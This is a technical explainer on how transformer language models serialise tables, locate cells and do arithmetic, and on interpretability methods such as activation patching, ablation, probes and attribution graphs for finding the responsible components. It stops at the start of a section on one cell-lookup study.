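# How transformers look up table cells and reason with numbers, and how the responsible components are located

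## What answering a question from a table requires of a transformer

People use large language models to answer questions about company accounts, spreadsheets and databases. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of small units and predict the next one. Because a two-dimensional table reaches the model as a one-dimensional sequence, a model that reports a company's profit growth has to work out which number belongs to which row and column, and then calculate the growth. Mechanistic interpretability studies how networks do this internally. Researchers read a network's internal activity, or alter it and record how the answer changes, to find the parts responsible.

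Take a small income statement, in millions of dollars:

| Item | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412 | 450 |
| Operating costs | 305 | 329 |
| Operating income | 107 | 121 |

Suppose the question is "By how much did operating income grow?" A person finds the bottom row, subtracts 107 from 121 and answers 14 million dollars, or 13.1%. The task is trivial with a printed table, mostly because a person can see the rows and columns.

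### From a grid to a line

A program that puts this table into a prompt usually writes it out row by row, with a delimiter such as "|" between cells and a line break (shown here as \n) after each row:

`Item | 2023 | 2024 \n Revenue | 412 | 450 \n Operating costs | 305 | 329 \n Operating income | 107 | 121`

*Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form of a serialised table: for m columns and n rows of data, the headers come first, then the cells of row 1, then those of row 2, and so on, making m(n + 1) entries in all. Horizontal neighbours are one entry apart and vertical neighbours are m entries apart, so adding a column, such as another year in the income statement, widens the vertical gaps. In that statement, counting every word, number and delimiter as one unit, 121 comes two units after 107, seven after 329, the number directly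 above it, and twenty after its own header, 2024.

The input also loses the table's alignment on the page, so only the number of delimiters before 121 in its row places it under 2024 rather than 2023. *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model depends on these delimiters by inserting extra "|" characters before the target column in synthetic tables given to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 26.2%. Inserting random characters of equal length in the same place lowered it only to 66.5%.

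Writing the table column by column keeps each header next to its values but separates the cells of each row. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the same 256-cell tables in both orders. Accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with row order on tall tables (64 rows, 4 columns), and 35 to 59 points higher with column order on wide ones (4 rows, 64 columns). The errors also depended on the layout. On wide tables written by rows, one Qwen model chose a value from the correct row in 69% of prompts and from the correct column in 4%. The tables held random strings, and the experiment identifies no internal mechanism, but the result is mildly reassuring for accounts, because an income statement with thirty lines and three years is a tall table and so suits row order.

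### Tokens, and what happens to numbers

Before the text reaches the network, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Qwen models give each digit its own token, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) describe in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have one token for every number of up to three digits. So 121 is three tokens (1, 2, 1) for a Qwen model and one for a recent Llama model. In both cases the network receives learned vectors for the tokens rather than a numerical value, so whatever it encodes about 121 being larger than 107 comes from training on text.

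Llama 3.1 8B groups the digits of longer numbers in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into that model. The number 12450 becomes 124 and 50, although 450 on its own is one token. The place value of a digit in a token therefore depends on the length of the whole number. Commas fix this, since 12,450 splits into 12, a comma and 450. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that using commas to force this grouping from the right made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better at arithmetic, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Financial filings normally print the commas, so a data pipeline that strips them out may make arithmetic harder for the model.

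### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

The network turns each token into a vector and keeps one vector for each token position. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) builds its account of the transformer around it. Each of the model's layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, 64 in Qwen2.5-32B) reads from the residual stream and adds to it, first through attention heads and then through a feed-forward block, or MLP.

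An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position i is then compared with the key at every position j up to i, and the matches become weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), for j ≤ i

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The query and keys determine which positions the head copies information from, and the values determine what information it copies. For example, a head at the last token of the question might have a query that matches the keys at "Operating income" in the table, and copy information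 about that row to the last token.

MLP neurons never move anything between positions. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed input pattern, applies a non-linear function g, and adds a fixed output vector in proportion to the result. The whole block is a sum over its neurons u:

MLP(x) = Σᵤ g(x · w_in,ᵤ) w_out,ᵤ

Ferrando and colleagues describe the input weights as pattern detectors and the output weights as stored contents that a detection releases. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since the components' contributions are added together, a researcher can calculate (up to a rescaling) how much a given head or neuron added directly to the score for "14".

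### What the order of the prompt allows

The condition j ≤ i in the attention formula is the causal rule, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In a table written by rows, labels come before values, so the vector at 121 can include information from both "Operating income" and "2024", but the vector at the header 2024 cannot include information from 121.

The position of the question matters more, because the vectors at the table's cells can encode the question only if it comes before the table. If the table comes first, those vectors are the same whatever the user asks, and the model has to match the question to cells at the question's tokens or later, by attending back to the table.

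A different task shows most clearly how much such an ordering can reduce accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with causal attention on multiple-choice reading questions. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, after the answer options. Putting the passage last was hardly better than leaving it out. In BERT and similar models, whose positions attend in both directions, the gap was close to zero. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, as expected if the problem was that the options' vectors contained nothing from the passage.

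In those prompts the options needed information from the passage, but in a table prompt the table and the question could each use information from the other. Whichever comes first can't use what follows it, so the table doesn't necessarily belong first. One crude remedy is to send the whole prompt twice. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports that this raised accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and lowered it significantly in none. On the most table-like task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

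A model may also be able to encode the question without doing so. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested, in 16 models, whether a question about a word's letters changes the vectors of the word that follows it. Replacing the neutral opening "The word" with "In the word" changed the encoding as much as asking the question did.

Prompt order also matters for interpreting experiments. Zhang and colleagues define their prompt with the table before the question, but their printed sample puts the question first. In one experiment, they copied internal states between runs that differed only in the question. Copying the states at table cells changed the answers of Qwen models but had almost no effect on Llama models. If the table had come first, those states would have been identical in both runs and copying them could not have changed the answers, so the Qwen results imply that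 the question came first. This is a different problem from the one a model faces when a user pastes a table and then types a question.

Some evidence suggests that the causal rule also affects where attention falls within a table. *From Table to Cell* (2026) compared attention weights with the cells that human annotators marked as relevant. A relevant cell outranked an irrelevant one 62.8% of the time in a causal model and 67.7% of the time in models with two-way attention. The difference is modest, and the models also differ in their training.

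### The steps between question and answer

Answering "By how much did operating income grow?" takes a sequence of operations. The right-hand column below lists what each type of component could do, given what it can compute. Experiments are needed to determine which components actually do it in a trained model.

| Step | In the example | Components that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Match the row | "Operating income", not "Operating costs" | Attention heads that compare the question with row labels |
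| Match the columns | "Grow" implies 2024 against 2023 | MLP neurons to infer the two periods; attention heads to find their columns |
| Read the values | 121 and 107 | Attention heads that copy cell contents |
| Subtract | 121 − 107 = 14 | MLP neurons, at a position that holds both numbers |
| Divide | 14 / 107 = 13.1% | MLP neurons, in later layers |
| State unit and sign | An increase, in millions of dollars or in percent | Attention heads that copy from the caption; MLP neurons for the sign |

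Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, so matching and reading depend on them. A head can bring 121 and 107 to the same position, but it copies values through a fixed linear map, so the MLP neurons are better suited to converting the two numbers into the token for their difference.

Some of the steps are harder than they look. The two operating rows begin with the same word, so the first word alone doesn't identify the right row. The question doesn't include a year, and many filings print the latest year on the left, so the model can't safely assume that it should subtract the left column from the right. "By how much" could mean either dollars or a percentage.

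Errors at different steps tend to produce different wrong answers. Choosing the costs row gives 24, and choosing the revenue row gives 38. Reversing the years gives −14. Dividing by the wrong year's income gives 11.6% instead of 13.1%, which is hard to notice by eye.

### One forward pass, written steps, or code

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. If a model replies "13.1%" straight away, it must find the row, the columns and both values, subtract, and do enough of the division to settle the "13" before it produces the first token. These steps must also happen in order, because a subtraction in layer 20 can't use a value that only reaches the last position in layer 25. Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of immediate answer in their cell-location experiments.

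Writing out the steps loosens the constraint. Once the model has written "121 − 107 = 14", the 14 is an ordinary token in the input, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer onward. The new tokens also come after both the table and the question, so they can attend to both. Ok and Lee found that step-by-step answers reduced the average drop caused by the bad prompt order from 14.7 points to 7.5. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt made little difference once models reasoned in writing, which makes sense because such reasoning often starts by restating the request. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that step-by-step prompting also raises the share of attention that goes to the table.

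Written reasoning seems to help most where the model has to count. *NEEDLEINATABLE*, a benchmark by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), tests retrieval of cells by position ("the 3rd row and 4th column") and separately by label. GPT-4o scored 26.0% by position, against 65.9% for DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The gap was much narrower by label, at 68.3% against 81.0%. These are different models, so the gaps may not come from reasoning alone, and QwQ-32B, which also reasons at length, scored only 35.4% by position.

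Dutulescu and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which step-by-step prompting improved models' arithmetic only marginally. The models were better at setting up a calculation than at carrying it out.

A model can instead write code to retrieve the cells and do the arithmetic. If the table is loaded into a dataframe, a table object that a program can query, the model only needs to write an expression such as `t.loc["Operating income", "2024"] - t.loc["Operating income", "2023"]`, and the interpreter fetches the cells and subtracts exactly. Ma and colleagues recommend database queries or dataframes wherever a production system needs exact retrieval. The model still has to choose the right row, years, base and unit. If it writes "Operating costs" instead of "Operating income", the program runs without an error and returns the wrong answer, 24.

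## How components are located: interventions, probes and learned features

Researchers locate the components of a lookup by changing or reading activations, which are the vectors and numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Changing activations gives evidence about causes. Reading them takes less work and is mostly useful for deciding where to intervene.

### Swapping one activation

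Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. With the income statement above, the clean prompt could end in "What was operating income in 2024?" and the corrupted prompt in "What was operating income in 2023?", so the right answers are 121 and 107. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

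1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers compute from the altered state as usual.

If the model now answers 121 to a question about 2023, the swapped activation contained something that distinguishes the two questions.

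More often the answer shifts without flipping, so researchers measure the shift in logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer, here logit(121) − logit(107). The effect score of a patch is

effect = (LD_patch − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

Suppose LD is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The score is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75, so swapping this one activation closed three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Repeating the patched run for every head gives a score for each one.

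This experiment needs prompts with the same number of tokens, so that positions line up, and answers with different first tokens. Qwen models tokenise numbers digit by digit, so 121 and 107 both begin with the token 1, and the logit difference at the first token is zero whatever the researcher patches. The researcher can then either use other numbers in the table or include the 1 in the prompt, so that the model predicts the second digit.

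### Which way the patch goes

Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer, whereas noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

A score of 0.75 therefore marks an important component in denoising but means the opposite in noising. There the score starts at 1 and falls as the patch does damage, so 0.75 means the model kept three quarters of its preference for 121 without the component's clean output. Some papers report 1 minus the score for noising, and a reader who doesn't check the direction can misread a whole map of scores.

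Denoising and noising can also pick out different components. Suppose one head selects the row and another selects the column, and the corrupted prompt asks for operating costs in 2023, changing both the row and the year. Restoring only the column head makes the model look up operating costs in 2024, so it may answer 329. The preference for 121 hardly changes, and denoising one head at a time misses both heads. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one ruins the clean answer. If two heads are redundant, denoising finds both because restoring either is enough, but noising one at a time misses them because the other still works.

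A high denoising score is also weak evidence that a component computed the answer. A clean activation from layer 25 builds on everything the clean run computed up to that layer, so a head that only passes the answer along can score as high as the head that computed it.

Indirect object identification, a task that researchers have studied for years, shows how large the disagreement can be. The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped by hand a circuit of 26 heads that does this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. Later work uses the circuit as a benchmark. Its "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it, so they are similar to a head that copies a table cell.

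Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

interaction = LD_clean − LD_denoised − LD_noised + LD_corrupt

In the running example, denoising the head raised LD from −2.0 to 2.5, an effect of 4.5. If noising the same head lowers LD only from 4.0 to 3.0, an effect of 1.0, the interaction is 4.0 − 2.5 − 3.0 − 2.0 = −3.5. The rest of the model compensates for most of the loss when the head is noised. One name mover in GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. Its denoising effect of 2.58 logits is the largest of all 144 heads, but its noising effect of 0.29 logits ranks twelfth.

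Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ in one word. It was 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium when the corrupted prompt replaced all the names. The term depends on how far the activations move, which may be a long way in a head that switches from one table cell to another, even though changing one digit of the year in a question seems similar to the grammar task.

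### What the corrupted prompt and the metric pick out

A patch only traces the difference between its two prompts. When only the year changes, the heads that match the row "Operating income" do the same thing in both runs, so swapping their outputs has no effect even if the model couldn't answer without them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice questions, notes that the corrupted prompt in effect defines the task, and uses one set of prompts that swaps the answer's letter and another that swaps its content. The income statement allows at least four choices:

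| Change to the clean prompt | New answer | What patching can then locate |
|---|---|---|
| The question asks for 2023 | 107 | Selection of the column |
| The question asks for operating costs | 329 | Selection of the row |
| The headers 2023 and 2024 trade places | 107 | Use of the headers to identify columns |
| The cell 121 becomes 560 | 560 | Reading and carrying of the value |

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of which names to corrupt affects patching. Patching missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of John, but nearly every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first mention of each name.

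They also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, replacing a word with a similar one and adding random noise to the word's vector, a technique from earlier work on factual recall. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times higher than replacement did. Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, and when a name was replaced, they kept that pattern with the names' roles exchanged. With noise, they split their attention, putting 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. In a question about a table, changing 2024 to 2023 is safer than adding noise to 2024, because the result is still a question someone might ask.

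The choice of metric also affects which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda show that probability can miss heads that push against the right answer. If corruption has already cut the right answer's probability to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The same logit increase of 2 can also raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. In both papers that Nanda co-wrote, the preferred metric is the logit difference.

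Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that this measure can rise even when a patch only disrupts the run. In the corrupted run the model strongly favours 107, so any disruption will reduce that preference. If 121 and 107 end up equally unlikely, LD is 0 and the effect score is 2.0 / 6.0 = 0.33, although the patch has restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. With a table it also makes sense to record the logits of the other cells. If a patch makes the model answer 450, the model has used the right year but the wrong row, and the difference between 121 and 107 won't reveal it.

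### Removing components, and the backups that take over

Ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which removes what is specific to this table and question but keeps what the component always contributes, perhaps a general bias towards answering with a number.

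Zero ablation and mean ablation both show whether the model relies on a component to process the prompt, but not what the component does. Ablating a head that tracks the "|" delimiters might ruin the lookup, but so might ablating a head that recognises the text as a question. Both methods also produce states that may never occur in normal use. Zero plays no special role in the later layers' computation, and usually no actual input produces the mean activation.

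Ablation helped settle an older argument about attention maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns without changing predictions, and others in which removing heads with high average attention made little difference. A head that attends to 121 is therefore only a candidate for the head that performs the lookup.

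Redundancy is a harder problem, because if two heads can both fetch the value, removing either one leaves the answer intact and each looks unimportant. Some backup heads hardly contribute until another head fails. In GPT-2 small, the effect of noising one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda write that backups seem to recover only part of the loss, about 70% in one study, so the original head's effect usually remains visible, though much reduced.

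Removing heads in groups can reveal backup heads, but the effects of groups don't simply add up. Ablating the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other 118 push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone. The second figure alone would therefore understate the circuit's importance.

Failed patches need the same caution. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, says that if a patch doesn't change the output, the relevant information was somewhere else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other explanations: redundant circuits, a clean value that makes no sense in the corrupted context, or a computation spread over several places.

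### Following a path

An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component, so it can't show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head. Path patching restricts the change to the path from one component, the sender, to a later one, the receiver. The researcher computes the receiver's output using the sender's clean output and keeping everything else corrupted, then passes only the receiver's new output to the rest of the model.

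For lookup, the informative receiver is often a single input of a head, such as its query. Suppose head B, at an early layer, copies "2024" from the question to the last token, and head A, at a later layer, attends from the last token to a cell. Patching B's output into A's query alone tests whether the year affects where A attends. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a head's attention to a particular token can serve as the metric instead of the final answer. If A's attention moves from the cell containing 107 to the one containing 121 when only its query changes, B helps to choose the cell. If A's attention doesn't move but an ordinary patch of B still changes the answer, B affects the answer in some other way.

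The number of paths to test grows quickly. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads has 1,152 heads and about 645,000 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, before counting the positions in the prompt or the separate inputs of each head. Researchers therefore use coarser patches to draw up a short list, then test it with path patching.

### Gradients in place of patches

Even single patches are expensive, because each needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all of them at once. One backward pass gives the gradient of the metric M, such as LD, with respect to every activation a. If δ is the difference between an activation's values in the two runs, the estimated effect of swapping it is

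Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ

Estimating a patch's effect from the gradient assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two values. Attention fits this assumption poorly. For example, a head choosing between two cells, 107 and 121, puts 0.7% of its attention on 121 if that cell's score is 5 lower before the softmax. A patch that raises the score for 121 by 10 increases its share of attention to 99.3%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of only 6.6 percentage points. The estimate is about fifteen times too small because it misses the switch from one cell to the other, which a lookup needs.

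In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in attribution patching's estimates by comparing them with exact patches. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 20% for indirect object identification and 53% for factual recall. In GPT-2 small, one head ranked seventh by true effect but twenty-seventh by estimated effect, so a circuit of the top twenty heads by estimate would omit it.

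Their correction adds a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the metric. A large ratio of this term to the first estimate indicates that the straight-line assumption is failing. The missed head had a ratio of 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In one test, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the benefit for 28% of the compute. On factual recall in Llama, however, even the stronger, multi-step version only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. Attribution patching is good for screening, but a claim about a particular head still needs the exact patch.

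### Learned subspaces

Swapping a head's whole output, or the whole residual stream at a position, moves everything in it. A researcher who thinks that the model keeps a variable such as "which column" may want to swap that variable alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to find it. With h_o for the state in the original run and h_c for the state in the counterfactual run, it computes

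h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a small subspace. Rᵀh_o and Rᵀh_c are the coordinates of the two states in that subspace, and the formula replaces the first set with the second and leaves the rest of h_o unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the model's weights, until the swap gives the answers the hypothesis predicts. If the subspace holds the table column, copying it from a question about 2024 into one about 2023 should produce 121 and leave the table row unchanged. Researchers often report the share of test pairs for which this works.

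A successful intervention shows that a subspace can control the answer, but the model may not normally use it that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with simple algebra. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 1 in the 2024 prompt and −1 in the 2023 prompt, but no later layer reads it. The second would change the answer if it moved, but it is 0 in both runs, so neither coordinate matters to the lookup.

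Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The clean state (1, 0) has the coordinate 1/√2 along v, and the corrupted state (−1, 0) has −1/√2. Replacing the corrupted coordinate with the clean one gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer changes because the patch has activated a dormant pathway. Swapping the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged, which is why it is useful to compare the result with a whole-state patch.

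Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the name circuit. They also found a subspace that passed further tests, and argued that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves mention another interpretation, that the layer holds two real signals that normally cancel out and the patch moves only one.

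Later work suggests that the residual stream is a less safe place to intervene than it seemed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a single direction learned by DAS moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did, so the remainder must have had an opposing effect about twice as large as the input's.

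They trace most of this excess to the training objective, which usually rewards ever larger effects. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual objective, DAS exceeded the whole-state patch at most residual-stream sites inside the network, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect, and it did so mostly by altering attention. This is a concern for studies of lookup, because a learned direction might make the model attend to a cell it would otherwise have ignored. A DAS result for a "column variable" is much more convincing if the paper also reports the whole-state effect at the same site.

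### Reading a state without changing it

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from an activation. A linear probe for a number y has the form ŷ = wᵀh + b, and researchers usually grade it by R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of y. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. R² should be reported only on data the probe wasn't trained on, where it can fall below 0. To predict a category such as the column, researchers train a classifier and report its accuracy.

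A high probe score shows that the quantity can be read from the state, but the model may not use it. In the two-coordinate example above, a probe on the first coordinate would identify the year perfectly, although no later layer reads that coordinate. Probes can also detect something correlated with their target. If revenue and income grow every year in the training tables, a probe for "is this cell in the 2024 column?" could do well by detecting the larger number of each pair. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes probes as detecting correlations rather than causal variables.

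One check is to break the correlation in the test data, for instance by using tables in which half of the values fall. Another is to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes accordingly, preferably comparing the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists the lack of any such intervention as a common pitfall.

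A low score is just as easy to overinterpret. A linear probe can miss a quantity that is represented at another position or isn't encoded along a straight line. Digits arranged around a circle, for example, would be easy to recover from two coordinates together but hard to fit with one.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final conversion to vocabulary scores directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. At the last token, it might show equal scores for 107 and 121 at layer 20 and a clearly higher score for 121 at layer 26, which would suggest that the lookup finishes between those layers. It misses information that isn't yet in the form of an output token. A state could specify "second column, third row" exactly, and the logit lens might show nothing of interest until a later head used that information to fetch 121.

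### Sparse features and attribution graphs

All these methods require the researcher to decide what to look for, or to treat heads and neurons as the natural parts of the network. Often heads and neurons aren't the natural parts, because a single neuron or head can respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

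A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ, with most aⱼ equal to 0

Each fⱼ is a feature direction and aⱼ is its strength on this input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many active features, but part of x always remains unexplained. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they might label one "last column" if it activates on values in a table's last column. The label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

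A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it can stand in for the block. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders lets researchers draw an attribution graph for one prompt. The nodes are the active features, and the edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

To make those contributions add up, the original method froze the attention patterns, recording where each head attended and treating those weights as constants. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), from the Anthropic group that developed the graphs, say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. Their example is a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally that later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally",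 which shows that the model gave the name because it attended to it, but not why it attended there.

A graph with frozen attention could show 121 moving from its cell to the answer, and perhaps the arithmetic that follows. But it would not explain why the head attended to 121 instead of 107, which is the main question for table lookup, so a correct lookup and a lucky one could look the same.

The remedy of Kamath and colleagues starts from the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two states. If a sparse autoencoder writes the query position as Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ and the key position as Σⱼ bⱼfⱼ, the score becomes

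score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ) + bias and error terms

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is now an interaction between one feature at the query token and one at the key token. In a table, a large term might pair "asks about 2024" at the last token with "under the header 2024" at the cell. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

In the Aunt Sally example, this pointed to a key-side feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed it in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead.

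The method still has gaps. The formula explains the score of one cell, but the softmax weights each cell relative to all the others, so explaining why a head attended to 121 also requires explaining the scores of 107 and 450. The error terms can hide the interesting inputs, as they did when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model recognised a correct multiple-choice answer. The basic version also leaves out position when a model applies it inside the attention calculation, as current Llama and Qwen models do. The method can be extended to these models, and would have to be for tables, because a head may rely partly on distance and order to distinguish columns.

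### Heads chosen by their own score

If a researcher scores 1,152 heads on 100 prompts and keeps the top 20, patching those 20 heads on the same prompts is almost guaranteed to restore most of the answer, because the heads were chosen for restoring it. Noise also inflates the top scores. Even if no head had any effect, the highest of 1,152 independent scores would on average be more than three standard errors above zero.

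Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which generates a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which tests it on a wider range of prompts. In a confirmatory test, the researcher corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and measures the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it alone reproduces the full model's behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing on prompt families that were not used in the search and patching unrelated states as controls. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats how the components were chosen as part of the claim, to be recorded with the result.

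These precautions still leave assumptions that no single experiment removes and that papers seldom state. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in the field, activation patching assumes that the chosen components cover all the causal routes, that the patch doesn't activate dormant ones, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

### Finding a cell-lookup head

A reader with an open-weight model and a modest graphics card could use the following steps to look for an attention head that retrieves a table cell. The steps assume that the table comes before the question.

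1. **Build the prompts.** Generate several hundred small income statements with random values whose first tokens differ. Vary the number of years and their order, and let some values fall over time. Keep only the tables for which the model answers every version of the question correctly, and set half of them aside.

2. **Patch the residual stream.** Change only the year in the question, and swap the whole state at one layer and one position at a time. The states at the cells don't need testing, since they are the same in both runs. The effect should start at the year token and move to the last token in later layers.

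3. **Find out what moved.** Take a clean state from a different table, where operating income in 2024 was 560, and patch it into the last token of a run that asks about 2023 in the original table. If the answer becomes 121, the state contained the choice of column and the model had yet to fetch the value. If it becomes 560, the fetching was already over. The layers where 121 gives way to 560 are the place to look for the head.

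4. **Screen the heads in those layers.** Use attribution patching if there are too many to patch exactly. Then run exact patches in both directions on the best candidates and on any head with an unreliable estimate. Record the logits of all the cells.

5. **Look at the attention.** A lookup head should attend from the last token to 121 when the question says 2024 and to 107 when it says 2023. Its output should also raise the logit of the cell it attends to. A head with a large effect that attends somewhere else may be helping to choose the column.

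6. **Patch the query alone.** Give the candidate its clean query and leave all its other inputs corrupted. If its attention moves to 121 and the answer follows, the question controls the lookup through this head.

7. **Ablate on the tables set aside.** Replace the candidate's output with its mean, first alone and then together with the other candidates, and compare the damage with that from equally many random heads in the same layers. If only the joint ablation hurts, the heads probably back each other up.

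8. **Try to break the explanation.** In the original statement, 2024 is the last column, so a head that always chose the last number in the row would look right whenever the question was about 2024. Reverse the years, add a 2022 column, leave a cell empty, and ask about a row with a similar name. A head that fetches cells by their labels should follow the label each time, and one that has learned a position will return the wrong year.

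## How a model finds the cell where a row and a column meet

The main causal study of cell lookup is the February 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which concentrates on Qwen3-4B. They conclude that the model finds a cell in three stages. For the income statement and the question "What was operating income in 2024?", their account works like this:

1. In layers 1 to 16, attention heads match "operating income" and "2024" in the question to the same words in the table.
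2. In layers 17 to 23, column numbers take over from words. With "Item" as the first column, 2024 heads the third. The second "|" in the bottom row opens the third cell, so 121 also has column number 3, and the two numbers match.
3. From layer 24 on, a few heads copy 121 from its cell to the last token, where the model produces the answer.

There is good evidence that Qwen3-4B needs certain early heads for the lookup and relies on delimiters to find the column. It is much less clear how the model uses column numbers, because several of the experiments have problems in their design or description.

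### The task and the models

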